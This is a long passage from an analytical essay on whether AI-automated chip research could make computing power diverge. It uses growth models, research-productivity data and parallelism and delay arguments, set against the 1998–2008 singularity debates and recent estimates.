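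When Yudkowsky asked for a rough estimate, Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. Chips would not improve hundreds of times faster, however, because the manufacturing process limits the number of transistors on a chip, and developing a new process requires many physical experiments. Jed conservatively assumed that extra computing would not speed up that part at all. Yudkowsky replied that he had not realized Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

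Jed offered an explanation for why Moore's law had not already accelerated, if computing power matters so much to chip design. He said that chips had become hundreds of times more complex as well as much faster, and that both changes used up the additional computing power, so design cycles stayed about the same length. This is one engineer's account, but it suggests how design tasks could get harder as engineers get better tools, as Hanson claimed.

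It also provides a reason for Sullivan's objection, which had lacked one. If simulating a chip with twice as many transistors takes twice as much computing, then each generation of computers takes as long to simulate its successor as the previous generation took to simulate it. For that part of the research, the doubling time stays constant even if computers do everything. The explanation does not cover the time researchers spend thinking of new designs, and nobody knew how fast that work gets harder.

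Hanson also took part in the 2008 discussion, where he pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another without making growth accelerate. He called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that recursion does not always produce a steep curve, and wrote that when the returns on research are poor enough, the recursive version grows more slowly than the original. They still disagreed about which kind of returns real research has. Another reader asked how much of Moore's law was due to the growing number of people working on chips, which Hanson had wanted to know ten years earlier.

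### When would investment allow explosive growth?

Hanson had worked out his own conditions for explosive growth before the 1998 discussion began. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) noted that computing power had doubled about every two years, while consumption per person had doubled about every 35. He concluded that a technology could make the economy grow as fast as computing only if it raised the return on almost every kind of investment, including the worst project that anyone still considers worth funding.

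The worst project matters because investors compete to be first. They start a promising project as soon as they expect it to pay the market rate of return, even if starting later would pay more. When a technology makes good projects better, investors therefore compete harder and start them sooner, which uses up most of the extra profit. Growth speeds up substantially only if the technology creates so many good projects that even the worst one investors fund pays well.

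Few technologies are useful enough for that, since most production depends on many inputs and is limited by the one that improves most slowly. Hanson gave the example of electricity. If generating it became almost free, the economy would gain little at first, because most of the price consumers pay is for transporting it. Similarly, computers were quickly getting cheaper, but training people who understood both computers and the work they were used for was not getting cheaper as quickly.

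His model has three main equations:

r = p + a g

r = i A

g + n = s A

The market rate of return is r, the yearly growth of consumption per person is g, and population growth is n. People discount the future at a rate p, and a measures their aversion to risk. The first equation says that people who expect to be richer later demand a higher return for waiting. A is the total return on the worst project anyone funds, including benefits to people who did not invest in it, and i is the fraction that the investor gets. Finally, s is the fraction of capital that goes into making more capital. Combining the equations gives the growth of total consumption:

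g + n = s(p − a n)/(i − a s)

The denominator approaches zero as s approaches i/a, so growth can become as fast as one likes. Hanson set p at 3%, n at 1.4% and a at 1. He also assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors get half of the total return. With these values, the critical level of saving is 50%:

| Capital used to make more capital (s) | Total return required (A) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
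|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (estimate for 1995) | 10% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 45% | 32% | 14% | 5 years |
| 49% | 160% | 78% | 11 months |
| 49.9% | 1,600% | about 800% | 1 month |

These growth rates have no upper limit, but output remains finite at every date rather than diverging. The equations don't force saving toward 50% by any particular time. Reaching these rates would require technology to keep supplying investments with the enormous returns in the second column.

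Hanson estimated that saving had risen from 13% of its critical level in 1750 to 68% in 1995. At that pace, it would reach the critical level around 2150. He considered this possible but not obvious. The starting point relied on a very crude growth estimate from two countries, and investors' share of returns was largely a guess.

The model also assumes that investors have human patience. Hanson based his 3% discount rate on evolution. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so parents should value resources for a child a generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. Minds that run a thousand times faster than people, and are equally patient by their own clocks, would discount the future a thousand times faster by the calendar. Hanson's forecast of 2150 applies to an economy in which humans, or minds with similar preferences in calendar time, make the investments, and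 it does not rule out a faster transition among faster minds.

### What happens when machines replace workers?

On September 27, Hanson clarified that he had not denied that the singularity would happen, but had only said that its proponents had not made clear what it was or offered a coherent argument for it. His own best attempt at an argument was that the growth of the labor force limits economic growth, and that machine workers would remove this limit. Three days later, Hanson (1998) announced a formal model of the idea in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*.

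Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a fuller account of the model, starts from a standard equation for the world's output, Y:

Y = T L^α K^β M^γ

T is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output depends on each input. With α = 0.25, for instance, 10% more labor raises output by about 2.4%. Labor can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first, machine workers cost too much to build. Once they become cheap enough, investors can expand the labor force as fast as they like.

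When output grows at a steady rate g, the model gives

g = (t + α n + γ c)/(1 − β − γ)

where t is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population, and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson used 1% for t and 1.5% for n, and assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35%. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Output then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

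When machines replace human workers, labor becomes another kind of computer. Its exponent of 0.25 moves from α to γ, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. This happens partly because the numerator rises once the labor force no longer depends on a slowly growing population, and partly because the denominator shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23 now that the economy can invest its output in making more workers.

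Wages fall about as fast as computer prices because employers can replace any human worker with a machine. Hanson noted that people's incomes could still rise quickly if they owned a fixed share of the world's capital. Some jobs might also remain exclusively human, for example because customers value being served by a real person. If these jobs keep α at 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months.

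This is an enormous acceleration, but the model could not diverge. Hanson had built in the calendar reading of Moore's law, in which computer prices keep halving every two years no matter who designs the computers. When another member of the list suggested that technology should depend on the rest of the economy, Hanson said he had avoided this to escape "the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications".

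Hanson did try one version in which technology improves with experience: general technology rises with the total amount the world has produced, and computers get cheaper as people use more of them. He chose the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. He then let machines take over a tiny part of labor's contribution by lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241, which cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth was no longer possible, and the growth rate kept increasing.

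Machines had taken over only 4% of labor's contribution at that point. Hanson did not work out whether the acceleration would end in divergence or base his conclusions on this version. The result depends on computers continuing to get cheaper with experience as quickly as before. In his numbers, each tenfold increase in accumulated use cuts the price nearly eightfold. Yudkowsky's argument needed a similar assumption, that improvements do not become much harder to find. When Hanson allowed it, his equations also produced runaway growth.

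Hanson put more weight on history than on either model. In his post of September 27, he called the long-term trend in economic growth "the strongest case I've heard" for something like a singularity. The world economy's doubling time had fallen in a few large steps, and another step might be coming. In March 2000, he told the list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000) that his revised paper on this trend basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century.

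Hanson updated his forecast in a 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quotes. He wrote that innovators slow growth by using up the easy ideas, while a larger economy speeds it up by exploring more ideas. If the next transition resembled the last two, growth would become 60 to 250 times faster. He wrote that the economy would then double in a week to a month, but dividing its 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.

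Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, wondered how such forecasts fit with Hanson's earlier conclusion that a single new technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth. Hanson's September 1998 posts suggest an answer. Almost all production requires labor, so machine workers could raise returns throughout the economy in a way that cheap electricity could not. Machine workers might also speed up research on computers, but Hanson's main model rules this out by fixing the rate at which computers get cheaper.

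## How much harder has chip research become, and does that rule out divergence?

Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This refutes the premise that every doubling takes the same amount of work. It does not rule out divergence, because chips became about three million times as dense over the same period. If the researchers had sped up along with the chips, their speedup would have far outweighed the increase in difficulty.

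The same figures are much less informative about when computing power would diverge. The timing depends on how much an extra researcher contributes, which cannot be inferred from the industry's history.

### Counting the researchers

Hanson asked in 1998 whether anyone had figures on the growth of hardware research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) eventually supplied them. The paper tests whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a fixed rate, as many models of economic growth assume. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people working to improve it. If this ratio stays constant, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

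For chips, the economists took as given that density doubles every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Their working paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017), describes data on 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided each year's research spending by the average income of college-educated men that year, which gave the number of people the money could have hired. They called this the effective number of researchers, although firms spent part of the money on equipment and materials.

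The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

Hanson's impression was correct, because the research staff had grown enormously and the doubling time had not shrunk. There were about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so on average each one took about 14% more research than the one before.

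### Doubts about the measure

It is hard to decide which research belongs in the count. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so counting all of Intel's spending may exaggerate how much went into denser chips. Bloom and colleagues tried several alternatives, some of which weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra work for each doubling |
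|---|---|---|
| Every firm weighted by its semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 10% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 14% |
| All research at specialized chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and makers of other kinds of chips | 26-fold | 16% |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 31% |

The last row is the least informative. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of the 352-fold rise reflects Intel's own growth. But the rise is large in every row.

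The choice of wages and the measure of progress matter less. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) tries two other ways of converting spending into numbers of researchers, and the result for Moore's law hardly changes. When it replaces chip density with the semiconductor industry's productivity, meaning its output from a given quantity of inputs, difficulty rises somewhat faster, by about 23% for each doubling. If Moore's law was already slowing before 2014, research productivity fell by more than the estimate. If records of early research are missing, the rise in effort looks too steep, and research productivity fell by less.

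Some of the additional research may also have gone into competition between firms. A study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), found that the returns to research had risen sharply. It attributes the slow growth in overall productivity to rivals' inventions making a firm's knowledge obsolete faster than before. If this happened in the chip industry, firms needed part of the 18-fold increase in research just to keep up with one another, and the underlying problems got harder more slowly than the estimate implies. But the study covers manufacturing as a whole, so it is only weak evidence about chips.

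Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, which responded to an early draft, also disputed the word "harder", calling it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had by then gone through about 25 doublings, so the next doubling would add some 32 million times as much density as the first one had. A researcher in the 2010s therefore added far more density in a year than a researcher in the 1970s, even though the work was divided among many more people. Bloom and colleagues concede the point about wording and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the relevant question for recursive Moore's law, which is an assumption about doublings.

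### The growth equation

An equation that Charles Jones, one of the four economists, introduced in 1995 relates progress to difficulty and effort:

dA/dt = k A^(1−b) L^m

Here A is chip performance, L is research effort, and k sets the initial pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k L^m/A^b. Each doubling of A divides this rate by 2^b, so b measures how fast research gets harder. Each doubling of L multiplies the rate by 2^m, so m measures how much added effort helps. The value of m is 1 if twice the effort produces twice the progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.

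Both readings of Moore's law are special cases. If b = 0 and m = 1, each doubling takes a fixed amount of work, as recursive Moore's law assumes. If b and m are both 0, doublings come at fixed calendar intervals regardless of who does the research.

The growth rate stayed constant from 1971 to 2014, so the rising effort must have cancelled the rising difficulty. This requires b times the growth rate of A to equal m times the growth rate of L:

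b/m = 6.8%/35% ≈ 0.2

Bloom and colleagues set m to 1 and therefore report b as 0.2, the lowest positive value among their cases. They report 3.4 for the whole US economy, and 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Chips became the famous example of ideas getting harder to find because research productivity fell so far. It fell mainly because the industry pursued so many doublings, while the difficulty of research rose unusually little with each one.

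The difficulty still mattered a lot to human engineers. If m is 1 and the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the equation implies that density would have risen by a factor of about a thousand by 2014 instead of three million, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight. On these figures, Moore's law lasted because the industry kept expanding its research.

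### When machines do the research

Now suppose that machines take over all chip research, starting with the same capacity as the human staff, and that their effort rises in proportion to chip performance. Then L can be replaced by A:

dA/dt = k A^(1+m−b)

Moravec solved an equation of this form in 2003. Its solution diverges whenever the exponent is above 1, so computing power diverges if m is greater than b. Each doubling of chip performance makes research 2^b times harder but raises the researchers' output by a factor of 2^m. The next doubling comes sooner as long as 2^m is larger than 2^b, and with b/m at 0.2 it is much larger.

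On Yudkowsky's stepwise schedule, each doubling took half as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings took four years in total. If each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, the first three take 24, 14 and 8 months, and the whole series takes about 4.7 years.

In the smooth version, where researchers benefit from improvements immediately, computing power diverges after 1/(k(m − b)) years. An initial doubling time of two years makes k about 0.35:

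| m | b | Time to divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (fixed work per doubling) | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.2 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 14 years |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 36 years |
| 1 | 1 | never |

The measured rise in difficulty delays divergence by only about eight months if m is 1. Even the 352-fold rise at Intel and AMD would delay it by less than two years. b would be large enough to prevent divergence only if chip research had grown about three-million-fold in 43 years.

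So Hanson was right that the amount of work per doubling had not stayed fixed. That makes the argument's premise false, but it doesn't rule out divergence.

### Why the date is so uncertain

The ratio of b to m is 0.2 in every row of the table where b is between 0 and 1, so these rows all fit the industry's history equally well. On this model, the record supports divergence but does not distinguish a date four years away from one 36 years away.

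Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, explain in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) why the two exponents are so hard to separate. When effort and performance both grow exponentially, periods with more effort also have more advanced technology, so nobody can tell how much each affected the pace of progress. They found this problem in the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that the 67 yearly values gave only about as much information as three independent values for estimating b and m separately. The problem is worse for chips, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate, which leaves no variation in growth to compare with changes in effort.

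Erdil and colleagues also question whether the measured effort affected progress at all. For the US economy, they could not reject a value of zero for m at the usual level of statistical significance. They think a similar criticism applies to the paper's other cases. If m were zero for chips, machine researchers would not shorten the doubling time, no matter how fast they thought.

Because m measures the effect of additional effort, it could be low even if research is essential to better chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives one reason. Two teams that produce the same blueprint are no more useful than one, so adding researchers helps only if they can work on different tasks. When Bloom and colleagues tried m = 3/4 as a check, the estimated annual decline in research productivity fell from 6.8% to 5.1%. This lowers b in the same proportion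 and delays divergence from 3.6 years to 4.8.

If human researchers duplicated much of one another's work, recursion would be faster in Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in which the researchers think faster instead of becoming more numerous. Suppose that m was 0.5 for the human staff. The 18-fold increase in staff then amounted to little more than a fourfold increase in useful work, so b must have been only 0.1. Researchers who simply think faster do not duplicate one another any more than before, so their useful work might rise in proportion to their speed. With m = 1 for them and b still 0.1, computing power diverges after 3.2 years. This assumes that the human staff's inefficiency came from dividing the work among many people.

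The right version depends on what better chips provide. The historical figures are transistor counts, and processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. If denser chips mainly allow more machine researchers to run at once, m should be closer to its value for additional people.

### What the equation leaves out

The count of researchers leaves out improvements in the engineers' tools. A dollar spent on computing bought far more in 2014 than in 1971, but Bloom and colleagues convert both dollars into the number of people the money could have hired. If better computers made each engineer more productive, useful effort rose more than 18-fold, and the difficulty of research must have grown faster than b = 0.2 implies. This restates William Kitchen's 1996 objection in a form that allows a calculation.

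Suppose m is 1 and each doubling of computing power makes an engineer about 40% more productive. The steady pace of progress then implies a b of about 0.7. Machine researchers who speed up as fast as their tools would not get this productivity gain, because the tools would never become faster relative to them. Computing power would diverge after 9.6 years instead of 3.6. If each doubling made an engineer 74% more productive, b would equal 1, and machine researchers would never shorten the doubling time.

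Opinions on the size of this effect differ widely. It is negligible if Yudkowsky's 2008 guess about Intel was right. But it is large enough to prevent acceleration if computing power helps all chip research as much as Jed, the reader who had worked at Intel, thought it helped chip design.

The equation also treats research effort as the only input, although chip research needs experiments and factories as well. It keeps b constant, but problems might become much harder as chips approach physical limits. The historical estimate covers an 18-fold increase in effort, and machine researchers on a diverging curve would soon go far beyond that range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves it to future work to measure returns to research away from steady growth and to model hardware as a separate research sector.

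### The argument over diminishing returns

Yudkowsky had already moved the argument away from chips by the time the economists published their figures. His 2013 MIRI report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concerns the returns a mind gets from working to improve its own thinking. He still found it implausible that researchers running a million times faster than people would take the usual 18 months to produce the next generation of hardware. But he treated the size of the returns as an open question and considered the history of technology a poor guide to it, because the brains doing the research had not improved.

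He turned to evolution for evidence about better brains. The brains of humanity's ancestors roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and he saw no sign that natural selection needed longer and longer for each gain. He inferred that the returns to better thinking did not fall off steeply on the way to human intelligence. But engineers work differently from natural selection, so they may use up the easy improvements at a different rate.

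The philosopher David Thorstad drew the opposite conclusion from research on diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he opposes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He wrote that this claim rests on "implausible growth assumptions". The version accepted by *Philosophical Studies* instead calls the assumptions "undersupported", which puts more emphasis on the lack of evidence for them.

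One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He uses the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law as an example, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper. Another *Summary*, for Effective Altruism Forum readers, adds that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a substantial one over many cycles of self-improvement.

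The decline compounds, but so does the researchers' speed. With b = 0.2, research is 16 times harder after 20 doublings, but if m is 1, the researchers are also about a million times faster. The outcome depends on which factor grows faster, and in the chip industry's record, chip speed has grown faster than the difficulty of research. Moore's law is therefore a poor example for Thorstad's purpose. The US economy as a whole would be a better one, since its b of 3.4 is far above any likely value of m.

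Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Someone who accepts the growth equation still has to show that b stays low over a much larger range than anyone has observed, and that m is not close to zero. Thorstad also wrote about intelligence, while the equation describes chips, and a machine with a million times the computing power need not be orders of magnitude more intelligent.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, helped write *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics. Its abstract describes the singularity hypothesis as the idea that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This claim is easier to defend than the one Thorstad attacked, because progress could be rapid for some years without making machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It is close to what Bostrom called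 Verticality.

### Recent estimates for chips and software

Researchers now usually invert the ratio to r = m/b, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. The condition for acceleration is then r > 1. For chips between 1971 and 2014, r was about 5.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from the same figure, which Davidson had earlier estimated from computing power per dollar. They then adjust it for a world in which AI does the thinking:

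- They assume that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r to 3.
- Better chips can run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones. This might double r to 6.
- They expect r to fall as researchers use up the easier improvements, perhaps to 4.
- They lower it again, by an unspecified amount, because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

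They conclude that r is "comfortably above 1" and put the chance that automated chip research would accelerate by itself at roughly 65%. Only the starting figure comes from historical data, and they describe the piece as a rough research note. But without the most speculative step, the doubling for more capable AI, the same proportional reduction for harder research still leaves r at about 2.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the same authors, estimates that chip technology could improve computing power about another million-fold before reaching physical limits. That is about 20 doublings, nearly as many as the industry achieved between 1971 and 2014. With m = 0.5 and b = 0.1, performance would reach these limits about ten days before the date of divergence. They would therefore interrupt only the end of a seven-year acceleration, unless research became much harder first.

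Estimates for software are closer to the threshold. Erdil and colleagues examined several kinds of program and asked how quickly improvements reduced the computation or data needed for a given result:

| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
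| Linear programming (a type of optimization) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The best data were for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record every test they run. Its estimated r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

The figure for chips may be too high. It comes from dividing one growth rate by the other, and the same method gives an r of 2.4 for the chess program Stockfish. That is almost three times the more careful estimate, which uses the timing of changes in effort and performance. If the figure for chips were also three times too high, the true r would be about 1.7. Computing power would still diverge, but with m = 1 it would take about seven years. The error for chips is probably smaller, since the simple method works best when effort and performance have both grown steadily for a long time.

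Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same comparison for AI software and finds that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which corresponds to an r above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that automated software research would accelerate by itself at about 50%, compared with their 65% for chips.

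The growth equation also shows how gradual an acceleration can be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies it to AI software, where m exceeds b by 0.39. Software quality then has to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate reaches ten times its initial value. For chips, m would exceed b by 0.8 if m is 1, and about four doublings would be enough.

Progress in chips and progress in software could also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that use one another's results, in an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector's would be enough alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation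 of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

The economists Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about automating research alone. In their review of growth models, automating production, so that machines can build more machines, greatly raises the growth rate in a wide range of cases. Automating research speeds up this transformation but may not cause it unless production is automated too. For chips, this leaves open how much of the work consists of thinking.

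## Does research speed up in step with the computers that do it?

Research probably speeds up much less than the computers that do it. Recursive Moore's law requires all the work behind each new generation of chips to speed up as much as the chips do. Since the mid-2000s, chips have improved mostly by doing more calculations at once, not by finishing each one sooner, so it is easier to run more AI researchers than to run faster ones. Experiments and factory work also take time that faster thinking does not shorten. If even a small part of each doubling takes a fixed amount of time, computing power grows very fast but does not become infinite in a finite time.

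### A faster mind and more minds

Suppose a research problem takes 100 years of thought in total, and its longest chain of steps, each depending on the result of the last, takes five years. Twenty researchers would need at least five years to solve it, and so would a hundred, because nobody can start a step in the chain before the previous one is finished. But one researcher who thinks 100 times faster would solve it in a year, and twenty such researchers might need only 18 days.

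Yudkowsky relied on this difference when he made his researchers faster instead of more numerous. Max More disagreed in his comment for the 1998 discussion, writing that one AI might think much faster than one person, but that a community of people could do as well by dividing the work. In the example, that is true only for the first twenty people.

The growth equation that economists apply to research reflects this only in part, because an exponent m below 1 does not limit how fast progress can get. With m at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times faster, and a million times as many make it a thousand times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year. With unlimited labor, the equations imply unlimited progress, which is impossible if some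 problems have to be solved in sequence. Epoch AI therefore proposes adding a parameter for how far research can be done in parallel. With that parameter in the model, the past growth of a technology and of the research behind it no longer determines whether the feedback would explode.

This matters because current AI mainly offers a large number of workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how many AI researchers one company's computers could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers, though the paper says this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than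 today's models. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so the workforce would grow at least several hundredfold. How much faster research would go depends on how long its chains of dependent steps are.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Computers once got faster in the way the argument requires. A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it takes each second, doubled every two years from 1990 to 2004, rising from about 33 million in common desktop processors to 3.8 billion in the fastest. At the same pace, clock speeds would have reached about 4,000 billion by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year ran at about 6 billion.

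The reason was heat. A transistor uses power in proportion to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage, and the number of times it switches each second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, twice as many transistors fit into the same area. Capacitance and voltage can each fall by a factor of 1.4, and each transistor can switch 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so a chip with twice as many, all switching faster, gives off no more heat than before.

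This worked for as long as the voltage could fall. At low voltages a transistor no longer switches off completely, and current leaks through it. By the mid-2000s the leakage was so great that manufacturers could not reduce the voltage much further. At a fixed voltage, a smaller transistor that switches 1.4 times faster uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat. Manufacturers held clock speeds roughly steady and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. In 2004 Intel cancelled a faster successor to its main desktop processor and turned to chips with two processors.

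Sandberg had described something like this in his 1998 comment. He imagined that the next technology for shrinking components might arrive ten years late. The industry might meanwhile turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel, and he thought it might have moved in another direction by the time the new technology was ready.

Parallel hardware can still make a single mind faster, up to a point. The brain does many things at once, and each connection between neurons carries only about 100 signals a second. Suppose that simulating one signal takes 1,000 steps of a processor running at 5 billion steps a second. If moving data took no time, a machine with enough processors could run the brain 50,000 times faster than a biological one. Adding more processors after that would only let the machine run more brains. Language models have a similar limit. Many chips can share the calculation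 for one token, but the model needs that token before it can calculate the next.

So the end of clock-speed growth does not prevent a large increase in thinking speed. On these figures, Yudkowsky's researchers could get through 15 doublings before the chips stopped making them faster. But the speedup would have a limit, and the doublings can keep getting shorter only if the speedup keeps growing.

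### A "Surge, not a Singularity"

More's main objection was that thinking is only part of the work. Even a superfast intelligence would have to carry out experiments and wait for the results. To change the world it would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and slower machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He gave the example of business computers, which had been in wide use for decades before companies reorganized their work around them and productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," in which the step from human-level to much greater intelligence would take years, decades or even centuries.

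Some of these delays affect chip research more than others. A company whose researchers already run on computers could design its next chip before the rest of the economy reorganized, but it would still have to buy equipment and wait for experiments. More's example is therefore better evidence of how soon society would feel the effects than of how soon the next doubling would come.

Benford predicted that a "resistive term" would keep any singularity finite, and he also thought that superhuman minds would depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge disagreed, because he expected them to have their own infrastructure soon. He also thought that the world was entering an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that even owners of expensive old equipment would have to switch. This partly answers More's point about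 the slowness of institutions, but it doesn't explain how the first superhuman minds would get their own infrastructure, which they would have to build with the old kind.

Yudkowsky expected better machinery, such as molecular manufacturing and faster robots, to remove such delays. More had already allowed for this, writing that physical changes would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. The disagreement was therefore largely about which would come first. If superintelligence came first, it would have to develop nanotechnology with ordinary laboratory equipment. Bostrom thought it could do so fairly soon, but nobody had a way to estimate how many experiments it would need. As of 2026, large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing has not been developed, though AI might one day help to develop it.

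Chislenko was less worried about the pace of experiments than about what the fast hardware would run. He saw two ways to get beyond "very fast insects": slow humans could invent better methods, or programs could evolve automatically. Evolution has to test every generation, and he noted that some tests are slow, such as those of a spacecraft's control system, and that trial and error is too dangerous for some systems, such as software for nuclear power plants. Training has since produced programs that do useful research, so "very fast insects" no longer describes what fast hardware runs. His point about slow tests still holds, and it applies to chips too, because a new manufacturing process has to be tested in a real factory.

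### What a fixed delay does to the curve

A short calculation shows how much such delays matter. Suppose that human researchers need two years to double computer speed, and that a share s of that time is calendar-bound. The rest is thinking, which takes less time as the researchers speed up. When they run S times as fast as humans, the next doubling takes

2(s + (1 − s)/S) years

If s is 0, this is Yudkowsky's schedule. If s is 0.1, the first doubling takes two years, the second 13 months, the third 8 months and the fourth 5 months. After that, waiting takes up most of the time. However fast the researchers become, a doubling cannot take less than 2s years, which here is ten weeks. Computing power then doubles five times a year, or grows 32-fold. This growth is exponential, so computing power never becomes infinite.

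| Share of each doubling that is calendar-bound | Shortest possible doubling time | Eventual growth per year | Time for the first 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | divergence | just under 4 years |
| 1% | 1 week | about a million billion-fold | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 10 weeks | 32-fold | 7.6 years |
| 25% | 6 months | 4-fold | 13 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 2-fold | 22 years |
| 100% | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 40 years |

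Any fixed delay prevents divergence, but a delay of 1% hardly changes the first millionfold increase in speed. With a delay of 50%, growth would have looked familiar in the 1990s.

The calculation also makes Benford's "resistive term" precise. If the researchers benefit from each improvement immediately, speed grows as

dS/dt = (ln 2/2) S²/(1 − s + sS)

The denominator represents the resistance. Without it, this is the equation that diverges after 2.9 years. The denominator is close to 1 at first, but once S is large it cancels one of the two factors of S above it and leaves exponential growth. Some other resistive terms only delay the divergence. If failures destroy a fixed fraction of computing power each year, enough to halve the growth rate at the start, speed still becomes infinite after four years, because S² soon outgrows a loss that is only proportional to S. Benford was wrong that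 any simple drag would prevent this. The drag has to grow with the speed of research, as waiting does.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. It gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when only part of it can use extra processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science as a whole. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 65% faster. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, and its main simplification is to treat the shares of work as fixed.

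In practice, people work on whatever is holding them up. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. Human review of the code then became a bottleneck, so the company now has an AI reviewer read every proposed change as well. A share of work that looks fixed can therefore shrink when it becomes the main obstacle. But for computing power to diverge, the time per doubling must keep shrinking toward zero, fast enough for all the doubling times to add up to a finite total.

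The waiting might also grow. Suppose that the amounts of thinking and waiting required both increase by 14% with each doubling, as chip research did between 1971 and 2014, and that waiting starts at 10% of the total. The doubling time falls from two years to six months by the sixth doubling, then rises again and passes two years at the nineteenth. This is a surge in More's sense, with an end as well as a beginning. But harder research need not mean longer waits if engineers can use more equipment to run the extra experiments side by side.

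### How long it takes to make a chip

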